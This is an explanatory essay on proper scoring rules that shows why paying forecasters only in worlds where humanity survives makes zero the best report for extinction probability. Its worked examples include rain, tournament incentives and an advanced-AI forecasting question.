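# Why scoring forecasts only in surviving worlds elicits zero extinction probability

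## What is a scoring rule, and why does it usually reward honesty?

Forecasting tournaments, employers and readers judge forecasters by comparing their stated probabilities with what happened. They can do this for human extinction only if it doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody is left to pay or be paid. Under the formulas that tournaments normally use, a forecaster therefore earns the most by stating a probability of zero, whatever she believes.

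In *Human extinction by 2100*, jzima (2017) asked users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to forecast human extinction. The site plans to resolve the question (declare its outcome) in January 2100. Statisticians designed the usual scoring formulas to reward honesty, and they do so for ordinary events such as rain. The way these formulas work also explains why they fail for extinction.

A forecaster has two probabilities, which may differ. Her belief, q, is the probability she actually gives to the event by the stated date. Her report, r, is the probability she states. Other people see only r. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a number, her score, and here a higher score is always better. (Authors disagree about the sign. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties, as does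 most recent work, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat them as rewards.)

Before the outcome is known, the forecaster can only work out what a report will earn on average. This expected score weights the score in each outcome by her own belief:

expected score = q × (score if the event happens) + (1 − q) × (score if it does not)

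A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster's belief q, reporting r = q gives her the highest expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who cares only about her expected score therefore does best by reporting her belief.

Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability the forecaster assigned to whatever happened, so a report of 80% scores 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest report is about 17%, which scores 0.72 on average under this rule. A report of 5% averages 0.80, and a report of zero would average even more, so the rule rewards the forecaster for exaggerating in the direction she already leans.

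Weather forecasters ran into this problem early. Glenn Brier worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, where people had been arguing for half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that a forecaster often finds it easier to analyse how different forecasts would affect his grade than to analyse the weather. He proposed penalising the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome. He illustrated this with ten real forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. They earned a penalty of 0.19, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have earned a penalty of 0.42, and 20% every time 0.44. By the same formula, forecasting 0% every time would have earned 0.60.

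Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with first looking for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. They credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition, in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

### A 10% chance of rain

Turned into a reward that runs from 0 to 1, Brier's idea becomes the quadratic rule:

- if the event happens, the score is 1 − (1 − r)²
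- if it does not, the score is 1 − r²

This is one minus half of Brier's original penalty. Rescaling a rule in this way, or adding a constant to it, does not change the best report.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. If she reports 10%, she scores 0.19 on a wet day and 0.99 on a dry one, so her expected score is 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.910. If she reports 0%, she scores 0 on a wet day and 1 on a dry one, so her expected score is 0.900. The table adds other reports, and its last column gives the expected score under the logarithmic rule, the other rule in common use.

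| Report | Quadratic score if it rains | Quadratic score if it stays dry | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | minus infinity |
| 5% | 0.098 | 0.998 | 0.908 | −0.346 |
| 10% | 0.190 | 0.990 | 0.910 | −0.325 |
| 20% | 0.360 | 0.960 | 0.900 | −0.362 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | −0.693 |

Reporting zero instead of 10% lowers the forecaster's expected score from 0.910 to 0.900. It raises her score by 0.01 on a dry day, which she thinks has a 90% chance, so it adds 0.009 to her expected score. It lowers her score by 0.19 on a wet day, which she thinks has a 10% chance, so it subtracts 0.019. The net loss is 0.010. Only the penalty for a false "no" on a wet day keeps her at 10%, so if dry days alone were scored, zero would be the better report.

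The same holds for any belief. Multiplying out the quadratic rule gives

expected score = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

and the report appears only in the last term. A misreport therefore costs the square of its distance from the belief, which is why 0% and 20% do equally badly in the table.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, which is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, the best possible score, and one who was certain and wrong scores minus infinity. A forecaster who believes the event has probability q expects a score of q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). This is highest where its slope with respect to r is zero, which requires q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r) and therefore r = q.

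The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Metaculus calculates that a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. The site bases all its scores on this rule and, to keep them finite, accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. On its Baseline scale, where answering 50% scores 0, the best possible score is +99.9 and the worst is −897.

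There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery show what they have in common. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against her belief q, forms a curve. Under the quadratic rule this curve is 1 − q(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/2, where she is least sure of the outcome. Under mild conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when the curve bends upwards throughout and the scores come from its tangents. Reporting r selects the tangent that touches the curve at r. The height of that tangent at q = 1 is the score if the event happens, its height at q = 0 is the score if it does not, and its height at the forecaster's own belief is her expected score. Because the curve bends upwards, each tangent lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so she maximizes her expected score only by reporting her own belief.

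It follows, as Gneiting and Raftery also conclude, that when an event doesn't happen, the score always falls as the reported probability rises. In the table's dry-day column, it falls from 1.000 to 0.750. Under any strictly proper rule, then, a forecaster who reports some chance of rain scores lower on every dry day than if they had reported zero, and makes up the loss on wet days.

### What the reward takes for granted

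A score influences a forecaster only if something she wants depends on it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) reports that work in the 1960s and 1970s treated the score as a reward system for eliciting probabilities from experts.

The reward may be money, points and rank, or a title. In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up how far each forecaster's logarithmic scores beat those of the other participants across all the questions, and divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of that sum. Anyone whose sum is negative gets nothing. Metaculus also keeps accuracy leaderboards and awards medals. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, count the title of Superforecaster as a reward in itself because it brings prestige and helps careers. The company Good Judgment chooses Superforecasters from the top 2% of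 forecasters on its public site.

Each step that turns scores into rewards can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament with a perfect forecaster and 30 others, in which only the top three places counted. The perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.46% of the time when she reported her beliefs and 16.2% of the time when she deliberately distorted one forecast. With ten or more questions, the incentive to distort mostly disappeared.

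Another of their examples is closer to the extinction case because the weight given to a score depends on how the question resolves. Several platforms, including Good Judgment Open, averaged a forecaster's penalty over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and that otherwise the question runs for a full year and resolves as no. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only two of the fifty-two weeks averaged, so a false alarm during them adds almost nothing to the average penalty. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster who believes 10% should therefore report about 74%. The underlying quadratic rule is strictly proper, but averaging it over a period that depends on the outcome makes the final score improper.

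Metaculus guards against this by scoring the time after an early resolution as zero and including it in the average. It explains that a score is proper only if each day's weight is fixed in advance. This requirement applies to more than days. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts only on selected outcomes contradicts the assumptions behind standard evaluation methods.

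Sometimes forecasters weight the outcomes unevenly themselves. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked user of the platform CSET-Foretell on a question about antitrust suits against large technology companies. He would earn a lot of points if the answer was yes, but a no would probably come only after five years, when, he wrote, he would no longer care about his predictions there. The discount factor, d, measures this kind of impatience. It is the value today of one unit of money at a later date, leaving aside the risk of extinction. Someone who values $60 now and a certain $100 in ten years equally has a d of 0.6 for that date.

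Money, points, rank and reputation can serve as rewards in every outcome only if someone is always there to receive them. A rain forecaster meets this condition because, whether or not it rains, she is still there, as are the platform that credits her account and the colleagues who remember her forecast. After human extinction, none of these remain. An arrangement is survival-only scoring if the report affects the forecaster's reward only when humanity survives. Such an arrangement can be unintentional. An organiser who promises in good faith to apply the logarithmic rule to an extinction question in 2100 has set up survival-only scoring, because he can keep the promise only if humanity survives.

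In *Refuge Markets*, a blog post about a talk he had given at a 2008 conference, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that speculative markets have an obvious problem with the end of the world, since "no one is left afterward to collect on bets". He proposed that people trade spots in disaster shelters instead. Metaculus users encountered the problem with points rather than bets, so a forecaster could enter a probability without needing anyone to take the other side. One user half-jokingly recommended the lowest probability the site would accept, in a comment that a reader later quoted under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*.

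## Why is zero the best report when forecasters are paid only if humanity survives?

Suppose an organiser asks a forecaster for the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100, and promises to score her answer with a strictly proper rule when the date comes. Write S(r, survival) for the score she gets for a report of r if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, the organiser can't pay and she can't collect, so she ends up in the same situation whatever she reported. Let K be the value she puts on that situation. K may be zero, or it may be an enormous negative number. Her expected reward is

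expected reward = (1 − q) × S(r, survival) + q × K

Her report appears only in S(r, survival). The second term and the factor 1 − q are the same for every report. As long as she gives survival some chance (q is below 1), that factor is positive, so neither it nor the second term changes which report is best. She should therefore pick the report that scores highest if humanity survives.

A forecaster who is paid only if humanity survives does best by choosing the report r that maximises S(r, survival), and that report is zero. Suppose a second forecaster is certain that humanity will survive and could be paid in either outcome. Her probability of extinction is 0, so her expected score is also S(r, survival). Because the rule is strictly proper, she maximises that score only by reporting 0. The first forecaster should therefore report 0 too, even if she thinks extinction has a 10% or a 90%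 chance.

In the rain example, reporting zero instead of 10% added 0.009 to the forecaster's expected score on dry days and took away 0.019 on wet ones. If the event is extinction instead of rain, she still gains the 0.009, but nobody is left to impose the 0.019 loss.

### The survival score falls as the report rises

The survival score rises steadily as the reported extinction probability r falls, so zero is the best report. Under the quadratic rule, the score is 1 − r², which falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = 1. Its slope, −2r, is negative for every report above zero. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is ln(1 − r), which falls from 0 at r = 0 towards minus infinity as r approaches 1. Its slope, −1/(1 − r), is negative for every report below 1.

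For strictly proper rules in general, the fall follows from the tangent construction in the previous section. The score for a report of r if the event doesn't happen is the height at which the tangent to H at r meets the left edge of the graph, where H is the upward-bending curve of honest expected scores. In an example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the tangent for a report of 40% meets the left edge at about 0.7, which is the score if the event doesn't happen, and the right edge at about 0.3, which is the score if it does.

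To find the left-hand height, start at the point of contact, which has height H(r), and follow the tangent left over a distance r. The tangent has slope H′(r), so

S(r, survival) = H(r) − r × H′(r)

The derivative of this is −r × H″(r), because the H′(r) terms cancel. The same result appears in *Privacy Games* (2014). The curve bends upwards, so H″(r) is positive and the survival score falls as r rises. On the graph, as the point of contact moves right, the tangent turns anticlockwise and its left end drops.

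The formula reproduces both familiar scores. For the quadratic rule, the curve 1 − r(1 − r) gives a survival score of 1 − r². For the logarithmic rule, the curve r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), listed in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), gives a survival score of ln(1 − r).

The result holds even without the smooth curve this proof assumes. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) covers proper rules with jumps and corners, and even under these the survival score never rises as the reported extinction probability increases. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, the score may stay flat, and zero may then tie with other reports. In the extreme case, a rule gives everyone the same score whatever happens, so all reports tie.

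### What honesty costs

If a forecaster reports her belief q instead of zero, her expected reward falls by the difference between the two survival scores, multiplied by the probability that humanity survives. The loss is (1 − q) × q² under the quadratic rule and −(1 − q) × ln(1 − q) under the logarithmic rule. The table shows her expected reward from each report, with K set to zero.

| Belief | Quadratic, honest report | Quadratic, report of zero | Cost of honesty | Logarithmic, honest report | Logarithmic, report of zero | Cost of honesty |
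|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9899 | 0.9900 | 0.0001 | −0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.009 | −0.095 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.125 | −0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |

Suppose the organiser pays $10,000 times the quadratic score. Reporting her true extinction probability instead of zero then costs a forecaster about $1 on average if that probability is 1%, $90 if it is 10%, and $1,250 if it is 50%. Zero is still her best report if she discounts future money, because discounting reduces every possible payment in the same proportion. For example, if the payment comes in ten years and her discount factor d for that period is 0.6, the $90 loss is worth $54 to her today.

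Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss from reporting honestly rises with the forecaster's probability of extinction until that probability reaches two-thirds, where the loss is about 0.148. It then falls, because a forecaster who is nearly sure of extinction expects almost no payment whatever they report. Someone who puts extinction at 99% loses 0.0098 on average by saying so, about as much as someone who puts it at 10%.

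For small probabilities, the quadratic rule gives forecasters only a weak incentive to shade (to report less than they believe). The gain from shading to zero is roughly proportional to the square of the belief, so a forecaster who believes 1% gains only about a quarter as much as one who believes 2%. Most of the gain comes from the first half of the move toward zero. A forecaster who believes 10% gains 0.00675 by reporting 5%, compared with 0.009 by reporting zero. A forecaster with another reason to avoid zero, such as not wanting to look foolish, therefore loses very little by reporting a small positive number instead.

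The logarithmic rule gives a stronger incentive in this range. The two rules use different units, so one way to compare them is to measure gains as a share of the gain from moving from 50% to zero if humanity survives. Moving from 1% to zero earns 0.04% of that gain under the quadratic rule and 1.45% under the logarithmic rule, about 36 times as large a share.

This matters because Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic rule for forecasting such risks. They favour it over the quadratic rule because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities, and because a forecaster who wrongly declares something impossible scores minus infinity and can never recover. That penalty is a good reason to think hard before reporting zero for ordinary rare events, but nobody can impose it after extinction, and the logarithmic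 rule then just pays forecasters more for shading their reports towards zero. Karger and colleagues don't rely on the rule alone, and propose also rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's judgements.

### Why no other formula works

Perhaps the trouble lies in using rules that were designed for ordinary events, and a cleverer formula could make up for the missing payment. To test this, let the organiser pay any amount f(r) if humanity survives. The function f can rise, fall or have several peaks, and it doesn't have to be half of a proper rule. The forecaster's expected reward is now

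expected reward = (1 − q) × f(r) + q × K

Her belief still appears only in a common factor and in a term she can't affect, so the report that makes f(r) largest is best for her and for everyone else whose belief is below 1.

The organiser could, for example, pay 1 − (r − 0.07)² on survival. The best report is then 7%. That is honest for someone who believes 7%, but someone who believes 0.1% or 60% also does best by reporting 7%. If everyone responds to the incentive, the organiser receives identical reports and learns nothing from them about what anyone believes.

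No choice of f can avoid this. Suppose honesty were strictly best both for a forecaster who believes 5% and for one who believes 20%. Then f(5%) would have to be larger than f(20%), or the first forecaster would do at least as well by reporting 20%. But f(20%) would also have to be larger than f(5%), or the second would do at least as well by reporting 5%, and both can't be true. The organiser can at most make f(5%) and f(20%) equal, so that neither forecaster gains by switching. Doing this for every pair of beliefs means paying a flat fee, which neither rewards nor punishes honesty.

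More elaborate schemes fail for the same reason:

- **A menu of contracts.** The organiser could ask forecasters to choose a contract instead of stating a number. If every contract pays only on survival, they all rank the contracts by the size of the payment, whatever their beliefs.
- **Lottery tickets.** Some schemes for ordinary events pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that a forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't affect her report. If the organiser can hand over the prize only on survival, everyone wants the report with the best chance of winning.
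- **Other facts that survivors can observe.** The payment could also depend on, say, whether a nuclear war had occurred by 2100. This brings in the forecaster's probability of a nuclear war given survival, but 1 − q still multiplies the whole expression.

Survival payments can reward honesty when combined with suitable payments after a disaster. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* includes a proof that any payment schedule that never rises with the report, and is finite between 0 and 1, can serve as the survival half of some proper rule. For example, the schedule 1 − r² rewards honesty if the organiser can also pay 1 − (1 − r)² when the disaster happens. For q to affect the best report, the forecaster must receive some reward that depends on the report, either before the outcome or in worlds where the disaster happens, even if the payment in those worlds is only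 partial.

Survival-only scoring also removes the reward for researching the probability of extinction. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) model an expert who decides whether to pay for information before she reports, and they judge a scoring rule partly by how much it makes that information worth to her. To apply the same test here, suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10%, and a month of reading would move her to either 2% or 18%, with equal chances. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, the reading raises her expected score by 0.0064, from 0.9100 to 0.9164. Under survival-only scoring, she reports zero whether or not she does the reading, and her expected reward is 0.9 either way.

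### Which assumptions matter

The argument assumes that

- no reward that depends on the report reaches the forecaster if humanity dies out
- she prefers a larger reward to a smaller one
- her report doesn't change the probability of extinction
- she has no reason apart from the reward to prefer one report to another.

Zero is still the best report if the forecaster cares about extinction. Suppose she values it at K = −1,000, in the same units as the quadratic score, and believes it has a 10% chance of happening. She expects −99.100 if she reports zero and −99.109 if she reports 10%. The difference is 0.009, the same as when K is zero. Any finite K drops out of the comparison because reporting a lower number doesn't make extinction more likely.

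The argument also doesn't assume that the forecaster is neutral about risk, although her attitude to risk matters under ordinary scoring. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and whose client pays her $100 times the quadratic score. If she reports 75%, she receives $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. If she reports 50%, she receives $75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain $75, so she no longer has an incentive to report what she believes.

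Survival-only scoring removes this trade-off. With the $10,000 prize, a forecaster who reports 10% gets $9,900 if humanity survives, and one who reports zero gets $10,000. If humanity goes extinct, neither gets anything. Reporting zero is therefore better if humanity survives and no worse if it doesn't, so cautious and reckless forecasters make the same choice. A forecaster doesn't need a definite belief about the probability of extinction to make this choice, as long as she thinks survival is possible.

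Zero is also the best report when forecasters compete for prizes. In the small tournament that Sempere and Lawsen simulated, forecasters sometimes gained from distorting a report because only the top three places counted. On an extinction question, reporting zero gives a forecaster the highest possible total score in every world where humanity survives. She may tie with others who report zero, but a higher report wouldn't improve her place.

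A flawed incentive can take effect even if forecasters don't work any of this out. Sempere and Lawsen note that the forecasters who happen to follow it may become the top forecasters, and that people may treat their scores as feedback and learn the wrong lesson from them.

#### A wish to warn people

The result changes if the forecaster thinks her report could help prevent extinction. Statisticians call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) is about scoring them. If a high report might prompt governments to take precautions, q depends on r, so the value she places on extinction can affect which report is best for her.

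If a forecaster's report can affect the risk of extinction, even a small effect can outweigh the prize. Suppose she believes the probability of extinction is 10%, and survival is worth $10 million more to her than extinction. Reporting 10% instead of zero costs her $90 on average. She should still report 10% if she thinks doing so lowers the probability of extinction by more than 9 in a million.

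But a forecaster who wants to warn people doesn't necessarily report her belief. Suppose each additional percentage point in her report lowers the risk by the same small amount. If she thinks raising her report from 0% to 100% would lower the risk by 0.018 percentage points, her best report is about 10%. If she thinks it would lower the risk twice as much, her best report is about 20%, although her belief hasn't changed. Her report then depends mainly on how influential she thinks she is.

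In an ordinary setting, an organiser who knew exactly what a forecaster wanted might be able to adjust for this. But *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) concludes that when experts care about the decisions others base on their forecasts, an organiser who is unsure how much they care can't, in general, guarantee truthful reports. Karger and colleagues discuss a version of the problem in which policymakers ignore any risk below about 1%, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5% would be tempted to report a higher number. They advise against exaggerating because they think it would damage forecasters' credibility, and they would rather teach policymakers to take small probabilities seriously.

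#### Honesty for its own sake

Many people dislike lying, and this can also outweigh the incentive. If a forecaster would feel at least $90 worse for stating any number other than her belief of 10%, the prize in the example won't change her report. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about a forecasting tournament on extinction, is content to rely on this, arguing that reasonable people with good track records can be honest when they have no incentive either way. A flat fee gives them no such incentive, and quadratic scoring gives very little to someone who believes 1%. Under survival-only scoring, honesty has to overcome a larger incentive when the forecaster believes 50% or when the logarithmic rule is used.

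A forecaster might also report a number between their honest estimate and zero. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study people who can gain by misreporting because they care more about earlier rewards. They suspect that such forecasters distort their reports only slightly, since people strongly prefer to be honest and to be seen as honest.

A simple model shows what a compromise would look like here. Suppose that a lie costs the forecaster λ × (r − q)², where λ measures how much she dislikes lying, so that big lies feel much worse than small ones. If the organiser uses the quadratic rule and pays only on survival, her best report is

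r = λq / (λ + 1 − q)

She reports zero when λ is zero, and her report approaches her belief as λ grows. If she believes 10%, she reports 1% when λ is 0.1, 5% when λ is 0.9, and 9% when λ is 8.1. Her report then carries some information about her belief, but only because she dislikes lying, and other people don't know how strong that dislike is. A report of 5% might come from a scrupulous forecaster who believes 5%, or from a less scrupulous one who believes 10%.

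## What does scoring only in surviving worlds measure?

An organiser who waits until 2100 to pay for forecasts about wars, treaties or new technologies is also using survival-only scoring. The best report on these questions is the forecaster's probability of the event given that humanity survives to the scoring date, which is usually not zero. For extinction itself, that probability is zero by definition.

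This follows from a theorem about weighted scores. Economists and meteorologists often care more about some outcomes than others, such as heavy losses or severe storms, and a tempting way to reflect this is to multiply an ordinary score by a weight, w(y), that depends on the outcome y. Amisano and Giacomini did this with the logarithmic rule in 2007. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, objected that forecasters could game the resulting test. They showed that a proper rule stops being proper once the weight differs between outcomes. Let g(y) be the forecaster's true density, which describes how she spreads her probability over the possible outcomes. Her best report, as Lerch and colleagues state the result, is then

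f(y) = w(y) × g(y) / W

where W is the total of w(y) × g(y) over all outcomes. In other words, she multiplies each probability by its weight and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Her expected weighted score is the sum of g(y) × w(y) × score over all outcomes. Since g(y) × w(y) equals W × f(y), this sum is W times the ordinary expected score of somebody whose beliefs are f. Under a proper rule, that person does best by reporting f, and since her report can't change W, so does she.

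For example, if wet days count double, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 10% should report 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. The theorem also explains the 74% in Sempere and Lawsen's example of a question that might resolve after two weeks. In that example, an early yes got full weight and a no got 2/52 of it, so the forecaster should report 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%.

Survival-only scoring gives a weight of 1 to every outcome in which humanity survives and a weight of 0 to extinction. The forecaster therefore reports zero probability of extinction and scales up her other probabilities proportionally so that they sum to 1. Her report then measures her beliefs conditional on survival.

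### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues were worried about the opposite selection, in which people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe. A forecaster then does well by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, the press sought out the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists later won their appeal.

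They demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. In each case, the computer drew a mean from a normal distribution with variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the mean and reports the correct distribution. The "unconditional" forecaster doesn't know the mean and always reports the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knows the mean but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives each forecaster's average logarithmic penalty, which is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

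| Forecaster | All cases | Top 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is the best forecaster on the top 5% of cases, even though he is by far the worst on all cases. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's distribution is centred at 0.67 on average, because luck plays a large part in most outcomes that high. The extremist's is centred at 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2.

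Extinction is the opposite case, because people can examine the forecasts only if the catastrophe *doesn't* happen. A forecaster therefore does well by always predicting that it won't. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a similar example from supermarkets. Suppose a shop checks its sales forecasts only for items that sold nothing that day. Every forecast above zero will look too high, even if the forecasts were as good as they could be. In the same way, every extinction forecast above zero looks too high to the survivors.

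When Lerch and colleagues made the outcome in their simulation more predictable, the perfect forecaster came first even among the extreme cases, because the extremist then overshot. Greater predictability doesn't help in the extinction case, because a forecaster who reports zero for extinction can't overshoot.

Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. An evaluator would collect all the years for which somebody gave a 10% chance of a financial crisis, and check whether a crisis followed in about 10% of them. This works because the records include years with and without a crisis. It doesn't work for extinction forecasts, because the records can only include years in which extinction didn't happen.

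### A question about advanced AI

Suppose the question is whether somebody will develop advanced AI by 2040, with scoring at the end of that year. A forecaster believes there is a 60% chance. She also believes that humanity has a 20% chance of being extinct by then if AI arrives, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Her beliefs divide the future into four kinds of world:

| | Humanity survives | Humanity is extinct | Total |
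|---|---|---|---|
| AI by 2040 | 48% | 12% | 60% |
| No AI by 2040 | 39.6% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Total | 87.6% | 12.4% | 100% |

She can earn money only in the outcomes in the first column, so her best report is 48/87.6, or about 55%. With a $10,000 prize and the quadratic rule, reporting 60% instead would cost her about $24 on average.

The size of the distortion depends on how dangerous she thinks AI is. If the chance of extinction were 1% with or without AI, AI's arrival would not affect the chance of survival, and her best report would be the honest 60%. If the chance were still 1% without AI but 50% with it, she should report 43%, and if it were 90% with AI, she should report 13%. Two forecasters who report 55% and 13% may therefore disagree only about the chance of extinction after AI arrives, though someone who sees their reports will naturally conclude that they disagree about how soon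 it will arrive.

By contrast, forecasters have an incentive to overstate the chance of events that make humanity safer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a disarmament treaty, and thinks extinction has a 2% chance with the treaty and a 15% chance without it. She should report 33%, because the treaty is more common in the worlds where she is scored.

The probability given survival is the right number for some purposes. A pension fund planning for 2040 will have no one to pay if humanity goes extinct, so it can use the 55%. But a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 60% and the 20%, and it can't work them out from the 55%.

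Even if the government somehow learned the 60% from another source, it couldn't work out the chance of extinction. In odds, the best report is

odds reported = odds believed × (chance of survival with the event / chance of survival without it)

Here the odds are 1.5 × 0.80/0.99 = 1.21, which is a probability of 54.8%. The two survival chances affect the report only through their ratio. A more pessimistic forecaster, who gives humanity a 40% chance of surviving with AI and a 49.5% chance without it, has the same ratio and gives the same report. She puts the overall probability of extinction at 56%, while the first forecaster puts it at 12%. Adding more questions doesn't help, since two people who agree on everything given survival should give identical answers to all of them, however much they disagree about the probability of extinction.

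### The same adjustment in betting prices

Bettors face the same arithmetic. Suppose a contract pays $1 if advanced AI arrives by 2040 and nothing otherwise, and a trader treats extinction as cancelling the bet, because neither a gain nor a loss would then matter to her. Write E for the event and X for extinction before the contract settles. She breaks even at a price of

price = P(E) × (1 − P(X given E)) / (1 − P(X))

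By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of E given survival. In the AI example it is 0.6 × 0.8/0.876, or about 55 cents. If all traders shared her beliefs and reasoning, the price would understate the chance of AI by five percentage points.

The formula assumes that the stake costs her nothing if humanity dies out. That isn't quite true if she pays with cash she would otherwise have spent before 2040, because she gives up something in every world. Ignoring discounting, a "yes" contract is then worth 48 cents to her and a "no" contract 39.6 cents. The two add up to less than a dollar, but their ratio still implies 55%. If she can borrow the stake and repay it after the contract settles, the original formula applies again.

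Extinction also has to come before settlement. Suppose a contract pays out if a president presses a button that launches every missile three weeks later. The market settles while everybody is still alive, so the losers have to pay and the ordinary probability is the right price.

For most contracts the adjustment is tiny. Many run for a year or less, and few people think extinction within a year is very likely. If an event would cut the chance of extinction from 3% to 0.2%, the formula raises the price of a contract on it by only 3%, from 9 cents to about 9.3, an effect that would be hard to detect in real prices. Traders would also need to know which way to adjust, and this is often unclear. A new AI safety law, for example, could come from a careful government or from one reacting to a recent scare.

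### If some payment survives the disaster

Many of the disasters that people forecast would leave somebody alive. After a nuclear war the forecaster might be living, her account might still exist, and the money in it might buy something. Suppose that, if the disaster happens, she collects her reward with chance e. The theorem applies with a weight of e on the disaster and 1 on everything else, so her best report is

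r = eq / (eq + 1 − q)

The odds of her best report are e times the odds of her belief. If her belief is 10% and she has a 1% chance of collecting, her best report is 0.11%, just above the lowest forecast Metaculus accepts. The table shows the best report for other values.

| Belief | e = 0 | e = 1% | e = 10% | e = 50% | e = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.50% | 1% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% |
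| 50% | 0 | 0.99% | 9.1% | 33% | 50% |

When a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is small, she reports roughly e times that probability, so if she expects to collect half the time, she reports about half of what she believes. A slightly better chance of payment therefore brings her report only slightly closer to her belief.

An organiser who knew e could reverse the formula and recover q from the report, but a small error in e can produce a large error in q. Suppose e is really 1% and the organiser thinks it is 2%. He would turn the report of 0.11% into a belief of 5.3%, about half what the forecaster actually believes. The forecaster also has very little reason to get her report right, because with a $10,000 prize and the quadratic rule, reporting 0.11% instead of zero is worth about one cent to her.

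The weight e can also stand for how much the reward would be worth. If she is sure to collect but a dollar would buy a tenth as much after the disaster, e is 10%. Only she knows how much she would value the money, which may depend on where she lives. An Australian might expect her country to keep functioning after a nuclear war but doubt that US dollars would be worth much. This is an old difficulty in measuring beliefs. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that the probabilities people state can depend on what else they value besides the payments for stating them.

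### A proper score that pays only survivors

Pruss (2026), in *Epistemic utilities and death*, proves that a rule that scores only survivors can be proper, although the weighting theorem might suggest otherwise. Pruss, a philosopher, wanted to know how to value the accuracy of a person's beliefs when she may die at any moment.

In his model, a person with beliefs p either lives (L) or dies. If she lives, she updates her beliefs to p given L and earns the score of these *updated* beliefs under some proper rule s. If she dies, she earns 0.

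To see that this is proper, compare her with somebody who starts from different beliefs, p′, and updates in the same way. Suppose she is alive and has updated. Because s is proper, she expects her own updated beliefs to score at least as well as the alternative:

expected s(p given L) ≥ expected s(p′ given L)

Her probability of living is above zero, so multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality. Since death scores 0 on both sides, each side is then her expected score over life and death together. So, by her own beliefs, starting from p is at least as good as starting from anything else.

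Pruss's result is compatible with the weighting theorem because his rule adjusts the forecaster's stated probability for survival as part of the scoring, so she has no need to adjust it herself. Ordinary survival-only scoring uses the probability as stated, which is why she gains by adjusting it beforehand.

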